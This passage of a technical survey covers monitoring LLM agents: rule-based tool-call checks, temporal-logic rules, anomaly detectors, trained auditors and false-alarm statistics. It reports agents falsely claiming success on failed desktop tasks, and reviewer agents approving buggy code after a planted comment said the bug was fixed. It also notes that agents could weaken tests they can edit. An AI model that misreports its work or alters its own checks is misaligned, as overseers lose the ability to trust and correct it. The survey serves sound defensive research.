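| Source tracking | The system stores no claim without its source | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | A person examines the evidence and the proposed effects | 33% | 0 runs |
| Runtime policy | Fixed rules apply to each call and its arguments | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | A program compares the result with a requirement | 21% | 8 runs |
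| Coordination protocol | Fixed rules govern messages and handoffs | 19% | 4 runs |

An independent judge comes first because it can read almost anything, but it was seldom the most direct choice. Source tracking was the most direct choice more often, mainly because it would have rejected fabricated facts before another agent could use them. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

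Wang and colleagues did not re-run any of these tasks with a control in place. The 74% therefore means only that a judge would have had the relevant evidence available. The judge might still have failed to understand it, since the best of the six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested located the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. The percentages also leave out false alarms, because the sample contains only failures. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so catching the first might not have prevented it.

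Some of the controls are probably more useful than this sample suggests as well. In 92 of the runs, no agent interacted with a shared or outside system, because the tasks were questions and programming problems in sandboxes. A rule against unauthorised payments or a requirement that a person approve deletions would rarely apply there. Both could matter much more for an agent that works with customer accounts.

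### Crashes that looked like wrong answers

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the model provider's content filter reject a call in which the orchestrator was reviewing the team's progress. Each time, the orchestrator crashed, and the software running the experiment printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness printed an answer after the crash. This is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

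Human annotators for Who&When blamed the orchestrator for four of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, for the other 21. Some of those agents may well have made real errors before the crash. But a method that learns from this data to find the agent at fault gets credit for blaming the web-browsing agent in runs that the provider cut off. A check on the final answer alone would reject a wrong answer but would not show the developer that the team never finished. The harness can catch this kind of failure without a model, simply by treating the provider's error message as an error and reporting that the run has failed.

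## Rule-based checks on each step

A rule-based check compares a step with a fixed requirement and passes or rejects it, without using a language model. For example, a harness can catch a provider's error message with a few lines of code. The same step always gets the same verdict, usually within milliseconds.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a trip to Denver. The agent proposes calling the tool cancel_reservation with a reservation number. The airline refunds any booking within 24 hours, and its agents must get the customer's confirmation before they cancel anything. The harness can apply five checks to this call, and each needs more information than the one before.

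| Check | What the harness compares | A case it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The call with the tool's list of fields | The reservation number is missing |
| Permission | The tool and its arguments with the agent's rights | The reservation belongs to another customer |
| State | The call with the database | The customer booked three days ago and has no right to a refund |
| Test | The database after the call with the expected result | The reservation is still active |
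| Sequence | The call with the earlier steps | The customer has not confirmed |

### Format and schema

A schema lists the fields a call must contain and the type of value each can hold. Checking a call against the schema takes almost no compute, but any value of the right type passes, including the number of a reservation that does not exist.

Format errors can still stop a run, and Mulian and colleagues found them to be a common cause of failure. The team built 15 diagnostic tools and applied them to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system for businesses. Only four of the tools are rules, which check for stray characters, runaway repetition, Python code that does not parse, and details in the output that differ from the input. The other 11 use language models as judges.

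The researchers ran the tools on the logs of 24 finished tasks, then rewrote CUGA's prompts to fix the kinds of fault they had found. On 204 web tasks, the share that CUGA solved within three attempts rose from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o. Because these gains came from better prompts, they support using such tools to diagnose faults after a run, but they don't show how well the tools would work during one. Many of the problems the tools flagged were harmless, because the models often corrected small deviations themselves.

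In some settings, a schema check catches no errors. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used one on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and it never fired. The agent's mistakes there were mostly well-formed calls in the wrong order.

### Permission rules on tool calls

A permission rule specifies which calls an agent may make and with what arguments. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts such rules in a layer between the agent and its tools. The layer extracts all the text in a call's arguments and checks it against 22 patterns, such as suspicious database commands and paths to sensitive files. It then applies the developer's own policies and allows the call, blocks it, or pauses the agent while a person reviews it.

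Across 1,000 calls on a local machine, the layer added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A call to a language model usually takes a second or more, so users would hardly notice the delay. The layer also raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. All six came from legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a known attack, so the false alarm rate would depend on how often an agent writes such queries.

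Companies usually write their policies in ordinary prose. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules once, in advance, and a simple program then enforces them. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. When information is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

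Their program takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has agreed doesn't count. This protects against some fabrications.

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with a small open model (Gemma 4 26B) as the agent. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. In the airline tasks, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Most of the original violations were changes made without the required confirmation, and the 66.3% baseline drops to 36.8% if one confirmation can cover several announced changes. The agent also made only a third as many changes with the rules in place, because the program refused the rest.

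With the rules, the agent's success rate on a single attempt there rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance. The rate of succeeding on all three of three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, which probably isn't chance. In the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and the success rate barely changed.

### Comparison with the actual state

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the tool call. A reservation number doesn't show when the customer booked, so the harness has to look up the date. Many tools don't check these rules themselves and will execute any well-formed call. When Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left wrong data behind without any tool reporting an error.

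The researchers put four small programs in front of the tools that change data. One of them reads the reservation before a cancellation and checks the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the cancellation breaks the policy, the agent gets the reason instead of a result and can try something else. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, and by almost the same amount when they repeated the test with 750 attempts. With the stronger GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test.

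These checks help only where the tools accept forbidden calls. The retail tools in the same benchmark already reject many of them. With checks added, the success rate on eight retail tasks went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug in one check also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

A harness can also compare an agent's assumptions about data with what the data contain. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system for agents that analyse files. The agent uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. Each operation declares its inputs, and RADAR records what the operation found.

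Suppose an agent has listed every value in a country column and found only "USA" and "Canada". If it then filters for "United States", RADAR rejects the query and returns the real values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" might appear in the rows the agent has not read. On another task, an agent without RADAR had to place two top-five rankings side by side but did not specify how to match the rows. The query ran and returned a table of all 25 combinations. When an agent with RADAR wrote a similar query for the same task, RADAR rejected it before it ran, and the agent then matched the rows by rank.

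Yan and colleagues tested RADAR on 1,054 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and counted silent errors, which are wrong results with no sign of failure. RADAR made 289, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, a rival system that repeatedly verifies its own plans. But RADAR also explores the files differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. With the checks and the related feedback and repairs switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors, so these features together reduced silent errors by about 23%.

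### Tests during a run

Once a call has run, the harness can check its effect. After the cancellation, it can reread the reservation and confirm that the booking is inactive, the refund is correct and nothing else in the account has changed. This catches a tool that returns success without doing anything, and an agent that reports a cancellation it never made.

For code, the harness can run a test suite after each change. A test that has failed from the start may only mean that the work is unfinished, so it helps to compare each result with the previous one. If a test passed before the latest change and fails after it, that suggests that the change broke something.

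Small tests written for one stage of a task can be more useful than the full suite. In the run where GPT-5 wrote a whole website into the wrong folder, a test that checked for the first page in the repository's folder would have failed as soon as the agent finished that page. The agent should not be able to edit such tests, because it could weaken them in order to pass.

### Rules over sequences of actions

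The rule that an agent must not cancel before the customer confirms concerns the order of events. Linear temporal logic, which engineers have long used to verify hardware and software, gives such rules an exact form. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p holds at every step from now on, ◇p means that p holds at some step, and p U q means that p holds until q becomes true. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

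(¬cancel U confirm) ∨ □¬cancel

The first part forbids a cancellation until the customer confirms. The second part allows runs in which the customer never confirms and the agent never cancels. These runs would otherwise break the rule, because U requires the second event, here the confirmation, to happen eventually.

A program can check the formula by rewriting it after every step, so that it describes what the rest of the run must satisfy. If the agent only looks up the reservation, the formula stays the same. If the customer then confirms, the formula becomes true and checking can stop. If the agent cancels before the customer confirms, the formula becomes false, and no later step can change that. To prevent the violation, the harness can apply the same rewrite to a proposed call before running it, and reject the call if the formula would become false.

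This formula would let the agent cancel every reservation in the account after one confirmation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a version of the logic with variables, so that a rule can require a separate confirmation for each reservation. Yu and colleagues' program solves the same problem by accepting each confirmation for only one change.

Some rules can't be checked until a run ends. If an agent must eventually pay every invoice, an unpaid invoice isn't a violation yet, because the agent might still pay it. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to the end check.

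They tested seven models on artificial tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. In one setting, the harness blocked any call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models then followed the procedure more closely, with the largest gains among the weakest models, and average accuracy rose by about two percentage points. In another setting, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four of the models, because they had no chance to recover. The researchers derived the rules from a known correct run of each task, which a developer wouldn't have for a new task.

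Even short rules can catch failed handoffs. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applied three of them to a demonstration team with one agent for weather, one for greetings and one for farewells. The rules flagged 3 of 10 runs when two of the agents used a small model, and none of 10 when all three used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the failed run shown in the paper, the greeting agent tried to return control to the weather agent but transferred it to itself.

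*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules of this kind even earlier, while the model is still generating the tool call.

### Recognising and predicting violations

A program can easily tell when an agent calls the cancellation tool. It is harder to tell whether a customer has confirmed, because customers can phrase this in many ways. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels the events at each step, and a program applies the temporal rules to the labels. The program's results are reliable only if the labels are correct.

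In three simulated environments, this combination found violations more accurately than language models that read the whole log and judged it themselves. Even small models did better as labellers than the largest models did as judges. In a separate experiment that suggests why, models had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models made more mistakes once the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy was close to chance at longer distances. The leading models handled this simple rule well but also became less accurate on complex ones. Developers should therefore probably use a program to check rules about order.

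*Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems* (Alamdari et al., first presented at a 2025 ICML workshop) describes another method meant to prevent violations. At each step, a monitor samples possible continuations over the next three steps and estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule. If the risk is too high, the harness can choose the best of five new outputs, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or use the output of a model instructed only to obey the rules.

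For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations in 40 runs per method, and task performance did not drop significantly. Developers would still have to find out which intervention works for their agent. Sampling also takes extra model calls, so this method loses much of the speed and low cost of ordinary rules.

### Anomaly detectors

Developers can also look for errors without specifying them in advance. An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trained one on more than 2,000 normal runs for each application tested. The detector uses small neural networks that compress the record of a run and then try to reconstruct it. The record includes how long each agent worked, how many tokens it used and what its model wrote. Because the networks learned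 only from normal runs, they reconstruct unusual ones badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

Across five types of problem, some of them deliberate attacks, the detector caught an average of 76% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on an average of 28% of normal ones. It took 0.068 seconds per decision. On hallucinations, the type closest to ordinary mistakes, it caught 63% with a 10% false alarm rate, while a GPT-4o judge caught 25% with a 6% false alarm rate.

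Half of the test runs were faulty, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in normal use. If only 5% of runs were faulty, the average figures imply that about one alarm in eight would be correct. Solomon and colleagues reduced false alarms by roughly 60% by having a language model review each alarm. They scored logs of whole runs, so their results don't show how early in a run the detector would flag a problem. Developers may have to retrain the detector when they update the application.

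### What rules miss and what they wrongly block

A rule checks only the property its author wrote down. Suppose the airline's customer booked two trips that morning, one to Denver and one to Dallas, and wants to cancel the Denver trip. The agent mixes them up, asks whether it should cancel "your reservation", gets a yes and proposes to cancel Dallas. The reservation number has the right format, the booking belongs to the customer, the airline will refund it, and the customer has confirmed. After the call, the database shows a cancelled reservation and a correct refund. All five checks pass, even though the agent cancelled the wrong trip.

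A developer who foresees this mistake can require the agent to name the destination when it asks for confirmation, but that doesn't catch the mistakes nobody foresaw. RADAR's results show the same limit. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A valid query can still cover the wrong years, and an auditing model or a person has to catch that error because it requires judging what the user meant.

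Rule-based checks also miss violations that no rule covers. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 violations that got through fell under two policy clauses for which the program had no rule.

Faulty rules can do more damage than missing ones. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the retail policy, the model turned the instruction to authenticate customers first into a ban on every tool until authentication. The ban included the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Automatic checks caught this error, and they repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy because of such structural defects.

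Other faults appear only in use. A telecom company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when an agent should request it. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying the rules on recorded runs, where the ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Rules written by people can have such faults too. Reddy and colleagues' hand-written baggage rule blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were correct. Their cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, none of them wrongly, and produced nearly all of the improvement. A developer who already has recorded runs can replay each rule on them with little effort before letting it block anything.

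Developers also have to decide what happens to a call when the check itself breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in a check doesn't stop good work. For a payment or a deletion, it is usually safer to block the call and ask a person.

Even a correct rejection doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. In one of the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues' checks blocked a forbidden change, but the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

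## Models that audit a run as it unfolds

None of the airline's five rule-based checks could catch the cancellation of the wrong trip, because that requires judging what the customer meant. A language model can make such judgements but can also get them wrong, and an auditor that reads every step of a run has many chances to interrupt good work.

### The Inspector

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an early auditor of this kind, the Inspector, which the researchers added to teams of agents. It intercepts every message between agents and corrects any errors it finds before the message goes on. The researchers also tried the Challenger, an instruction telling each agent to question what it receives from the others.

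One team, made up of an analyst, a coder and a tester, solved 76.2% of a set of short programming problems. Its score fell to 43.3% when the researchers rewrote the coder's instructions to make it produce hard-to-notice errors. Adding the Inspector raised the score to 74.4%, and adding the Challenger as well raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The Inspector did less well when the researchers inserted errors directly into the coder's messages. Those errors lowered the score to 40.9%, and the Inspector raised it to 67.7%, compared with 72.0% for the Challenger.

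But the Inspector raised the original, unsabotaged team's score only from 76.2% to 76.4%. That team still failed on almost a quarter of the problems, so the Inspector repaired planted errors well but found few of the agents' own mistakes. The experiments also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

Because the Inspector rewrites messages instead of flagging errors, the experiment doesn't show how often it judged correct work to be wrong. Later auditors usually give an explicit verdict, so researchers can count false alarms and missed errors separately.

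### Continue or alarm

AgentForesight, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, evaluates the run so far after every step and outputs either "continue" or "alarm". An alarm identifies the agent responsible and a step, which can be the current one or an earlier one.

The alarm should come at the decisive error, which has a formal definition. Let Ω be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

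k* = the smallest k for which replacing turn k with a correct turn can lead to a run with Ω = 1

Taken literally, this would often point to a first step with nothing wrong in it, because an agent that starts over may well succeed. The definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When dataset, avoids the problem by considering only steps that contain a mistake. Zhang and colleagues apply the same condition when labeling their data, since their verifying models must confirm that the proposed error is real.

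### Teaching a small model to audit

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 runs by teams of agents, all using GPT-5.4-mini. Of these, 1,158 were sound and 1,114 had failed. The runs cover coding, mathematics and a third group labelled "Agentic", mostly research questions that require web searches. They are short, averaging 11.5 turns.

Some of the failures occurred naturally, and for these a group of model calls proposed and verified the decisive step. The researchers made the others by taking a sound run, picking a step and having a model rewrite it with a particular fault, such as a calculation error or a misread test result. They kept the new run only if it failed. The decisive step is the rewritten one, so it needs no further labelling. All 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 mathematics failures came from planted faults, while at least 322 of the 470 Agentic failures occurred naturally.

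Planted failures can be much easier to catch than natural ones. In one planted failure, a coder had written a function that recognises palindromes, and it had passed every test. In the rewritten step, the tester reported signs of an off-by-one error and rejected the code. An auditor only has to compare this claim with the test results in the previous step. In a natural failure, the task was to find the location of the hotel and casino where Bill Cosby recorded his third album. The search agent found the right hotel, the Flamingo, but gave its name instead of its location, and the manager passed this on as the answer. To catch this error, the auditor has to remember that the task was to find a location.

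The researchers used these runs to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two stages. The first stage uses pairs of prefixes that differ by one turn. One prefix stops just before the decisive error, so the right verdict is to continue. The other includes the error, so the right verdict is an alarm. For each prefix x, training compares the right verdict v* with a wrong verdict v that the untrained model had produced. It minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and

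Δ = log [π(v*|x) / π₀(v*|x)] − log [π(v|x) / π₀(v|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a verdict, and π₀ is the same probability for the untrained model. The loss falls when the right verdict becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. Because the two prefixes are almost identical, the model can do well on both only if it responds to the turn that contains the error.

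The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model gives eight answers for each prefix, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. On a sound prefix, "continue" earns 1 and an alarm earns −1. On a prefix that contains the error, "continue" earns −1, while an alarm that names step k̂ earns

w₁ · exp(−(k̂ − k*)² / 2s²) + w₂ · r

where r is the credit for naming the right agent, s sets how quickly the reward falls with distance, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. An alarm that is one step off therefore still earns part of the reward.

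### What the auditor caught

The main score, Exact-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of failed runs in which the auditor named the exact decisive step and the share of its alarms that named that step. The untrained model scored 21.1 out of 100. The first stage alone raised this to 35.6, the second alone to 50.4, and both together to 66.4. The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6 without special training.

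The paper's formula for Exact-F1 excludes alarms on sound runs, but the published scores are consistent only if these alarms are included. With them included, the percentages correspond to the following counts for the 332 test runs.

| Result | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 169 sound runs | 4 (2.4%) | 73 (43.2%) |
| Exact step named in 163 failed runs | 97 (59.5%) | 88 (54.0%) |
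| Another step named | 28 | 54 |
| No alarm on a failed run | 38 | 21 |

The biggest advantage of the trained auditor, AgentForesight-7B, is that it rarely interrupts sound work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught more of the failures but also flagged almost half of the sound runs. False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. If only 5% of runs failed, about 63% of AgentForesight-7B's alarms would be on failing runs, compared with about 10% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

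The small model is also faster, taking about one second per check on a single data-centre GPU, compared with 26 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its public interface. Checking twelve steps would take about twelve seconds with the small model and about five minutes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

AgentForesight-7B did worse on the tasks that look most like ordinary agent work. It scored 78.9 in coding and 77.4 in mathematics, but 48.7 on the Agentic tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41.8. So most of its lead comes from coding and mathematics, where the researchers planted most of the errors, using the same procedure for training and testing.

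The false-alarm rate is probably optimistic too, because Zhang and colleagues left out successful runs with visible flaws, which an auditor would be most likely to flag. In one of the four false alarms, an agent verifying an answer briefly marked it wrong, then corrected itself in the next step. Real runs contain many small mistakes like this that the agent soon corrects.

The auditor in these experiments read recorded runs turn by turn, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the labels. No agent received an alarm, so the results don't show whether an agent would have used one to finish the task.

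### Finding the error after a failure

Finding the decisive step is hard even when you have the complete record and know that something went wrong. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the 184 runs in Who&When, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Language models were then tested on the dataset in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. For the longer runs of Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. These scores are from 2025, but the low accuracy that Rahman and colleagues measured more recently suggests that the task is still difficult.

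Zhang and colleagues also ran their live auditor, AgentForesight-7B, on Who&When, and report that it named the exact step in 57.7% of cases, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. The two percentages can't refer to the same number of runs. They would fit 15 out of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, for example, so each score may cover only the runs in which that auditor raised an alarm. In that case, the two could have found about the same number of errors, and the trained auditor would have raised fewer misplaced alarms. The scores therefore don't show that a live auditor is four times as accurate as one working in hindsight.

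Who&When isn't enough to determine how useful a live auditor is, because it contains no successful runs. An auditor that flagged every run would score no worse on this dataset than one that flagged only failed runs.

### How false alarms add up

False alarms accumulate over a run much as errors do. If each check raises one with probability f, independently of the others, a sound run with N checks has at least one false alarm with probability

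1 − (1 − f)^N

If an auditor checks every step and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, a 50-step run with no errors has a 39% chance of being interrupted. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check. Checking less often also lowers the chance of a false alarm during the run, but errors then go unnoticed for longer.

The checks are not independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. An auditor that accepted a strange but harmless step will probably accept it again. The true figure is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, and it can't exceed N times f.

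A per-run false-alarm rate therefore depends on the length of the test runs. AgentForesight-7B's rate is 2.4% per run, for runs of about a dozen turns. If false alarms are independent across checks, that is about 0.2% per check, and a sound run of 100 steps would have a 19% chance of a false alarm.

Statisticians see the same problem when researchers check their data repeatedly and stop as soon as a result seems significant. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives an example from a related task, detecting when a model that grades other models' answers has begun to grade differently. A standard test, repeated as new data came in, raised false alarms on 75% of the stable streams in one dataset and 67% in another, while a test designed for repeated use raised them on about 3%.

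### Tests designed for repeated checks

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply such a test to agents. Their method takes the scores that any auditor gives to the steps of a run and decides when the evidence is strong enough for an alarm. After each step, it calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | failure) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | success)

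Suppose an auditor gives a low score to 30% of the steps in failing runs and 10% of those in successful runs, independently at each step. A low score multiplies M by 3, and any other score multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so M can rise for a while by chance but doesn't tend to grow. In a failing run, M tends to keep growing.

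This limits false alarms. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α, however many checks there are. A developer who accepts false alarms on up to 5% of successful runs would set the threshold at 20. In the example, M starts at 1, so three low scores in a row raise it to 27 and trigger an alarm, while one or two don't.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from a few hundred finished runs with a simple statistical model. Because the estimate is imperfect, the theorem no longer guarantees the limit. They therefore also set the threshold from data, by recording the highest value of M in each successful run of a separate sample and choosing a threshold that few of these values exceed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the limit then holds only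 with high probability, because the sample might be unrepresentative, but that the resulting threshold can catch more failures. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Treating an auditor's raw scores as probabilities caught 84% of the failing runs but flagged 60% of the successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and flagged 31% of the successful ones. That false-alarm rate is still much too high for most uses, and the method can't make up for a weak auditor. It only lets the developer set the allowed false-alarm rate and then catches as many failures as the auditor's scores permit.

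Sadhuka and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every alarm ended the run. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping would have saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. They leave retries after an alarm to future work.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, did act on their alarms. Their agent operated a desktop computer on 361 tasks and failed 71 of them. It claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use as a warning. The monitor uses no language model. It tracks signals such as the number of tokens, how much the screen changes, and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. It adds these up into a risk score Sₜ for each step and updates a running total:

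Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

Ordinary steps pull the total back towards zero, and a series of suspicious ones pushes it over the threshold. The threshold comes from successful runs, as in E-valuator. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of the successful runs. When alarms brought in a stronger model, the number of tasks completed in full rose from 290 to 305.

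All these guarantees apply only to runs like the ones used to set the threshold. If a developer changes the agent's model or gives it a new kind of task, the false-alarm rate can rise without warning, and the developer needs a fresh sample of runs. The guarantees also don't limit how many misses there are. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on a monitor called PrefixGuard showed that a monitor can rank runs well and still be of little use for raising a first alarm when the allowed false-alarm rate is low.

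### Errors that the agent and the auditor share

The number of errors that get past an auditor depends on how often it misses the kinds of errors that the particular agent makes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong, and an auditor misses 20% of errors in a general test. If the agent's errors are no harder to spot than those in the test, 2% of all steps will contain an error that the auditor misses. If the auditor misses 60% of the agent's errors because the two tend to make the same mistakes, the figure will be 6%.

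The risk is clearest when an agent checks itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent wrote a step because its model found that step most plausible, and that asking the same model again will probably produce the same opinion. Many teams of agents that appear to contain independent checkers have the same problem because, as Huang and colleagues observe, most teams run every agent on the same model.

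Huang and colleagues also found that a false comment in code can mislead an agent reviewing it. In one test, a coding agent wrote a function with a bug, and a second agent noticed it. When the researchers added a comment to the faulty line saying the bug had been corrected, the second agent approved the code. This happened in all six of the systems they studied.

A separate auditor avoids some of this, but Zhang and colleagues offer weak evidence for it. They compare AgentForesight-7B, which scored 66.4, with a method called Reflexion, which scored 23.4. Reflexion uses the same small model without their training and asks it at every step whether that step contains a critical error. But both methods checked the work of GPT-5.4-mini, so neither involved a model checking itself. The untrained model scored 21.1 as an ordinary external auditor, so the training explains the difference.

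Using a different model for the auditor may not be enough either, because different models tend to fail on the same tasks. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, compared seven recent models on 500 software problems. The models failed 28% of the time on average. All seven failed on 64 of the problems, which account for 45% of all the failures. If the models' failures had been independent, the expected number of problems that all seven failed would have been less than one. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, report a similar pattern for two open models that attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each, with a correlation of 0.86 between the models' success rates on individual tasks.

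These numbers measure how well models solve problems, not how well they judge solutions. A model can sometimes recognise a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve, for instance when a test fails or a claim has no source. Two models can also fail the same task by making different mistakes. The figures are still a reason to doubt that an auditor's errors are independent of the agent's. A developer can check this by measuring how often the auditor misses the agent's real errors, since planted errors may not reveal a shared weakness.

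The same concern applies to the data behind AgentForesight. GPT-5.4 judged which steps were wrong in the natural failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a closely related model. If the two share a misconception, GPT-5.4 may have mislabeled the resulting errors or missed them, and the auditor's test score wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Recognising a hard task instead of a failing run

Some monitors use the outcomes of similar runs to estimate the probability that a run will fail, rather than looking for a particular error. Because some tasks are harder than others, such a monitor can score well by predicting failure on the hard tasks, without using any evidence of how the current run is going.

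Researchers usually report a monitor's quality as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate a problem with this measure using two tasks from the web framework Django. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A monitor could give every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9 without using any information from the run.

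There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The monitor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Yet the monitor gives all ten attempts at a task the same score, so a developer can't use it to pick out the ones that will fail and interrupt them.

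In large datasets, almost all pairs of attempts involve different tasks or different agents. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, fewer than 0.07% of pairs compared two attempts by the same model at the same task. A measure based only on how often the model failed its other attempts at a task scored 0.945, as high as the best published monitors. When the researchers tested several monitors on pairs from the same task and model, the monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, far below the level at which stopping runs early would have been worthwhile in their simulations.

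One of the monitors, EarlyEval, scored 0.72 on the usual measure before the agent had taken a step. Another, Automata, had an inflated score because it was tested after the first 25% of each run. That point can't be identified until the run ends, so testing there revealed the run's final length. When Automata was tested at a fixed step instead, with about as much of the run to go on, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

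The monitors did improve later in a run. In one collection, their score for attempts at the same task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. They also worked much better on weak agents, scoring 0.83 on the weakest of 17 models and below 0.5 on the two strongest. Stronger agents may fail in less obvious ways, which would make this kind of monitoring harder as models improve, but the models also differed in other respects.

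Shi and Assunção found a second shortcut. On their 500 software problems, a score based only on how other models had done reached 0.92, while monitors that read the first steps of the run reached about 0.62. In comparisons between different models' runs on the same problem, the monitors scored about 0.60, slightly better than chance, but a score based only on which model was running reached 0.72. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the monitors were right only 42% of the time, apparently because they had learned to recognise the weaker models by their style. After accounting for the problem and the model, Shi and Assunção found no measurable benefit from reading the run.

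Most of the monitors in these two studies were fairly simple programs that classify text or count events. Neither study tested a large language model that reads each step for mistakes. An auditor such as AgentForesight-7B also has to name the step where the error occurred, and knowing that a task is hard doesn't help much with that. Such knowledge also helps less with its planted failures than with its natural ones, because each planted failure is an altered copy of a sound run on the same task.

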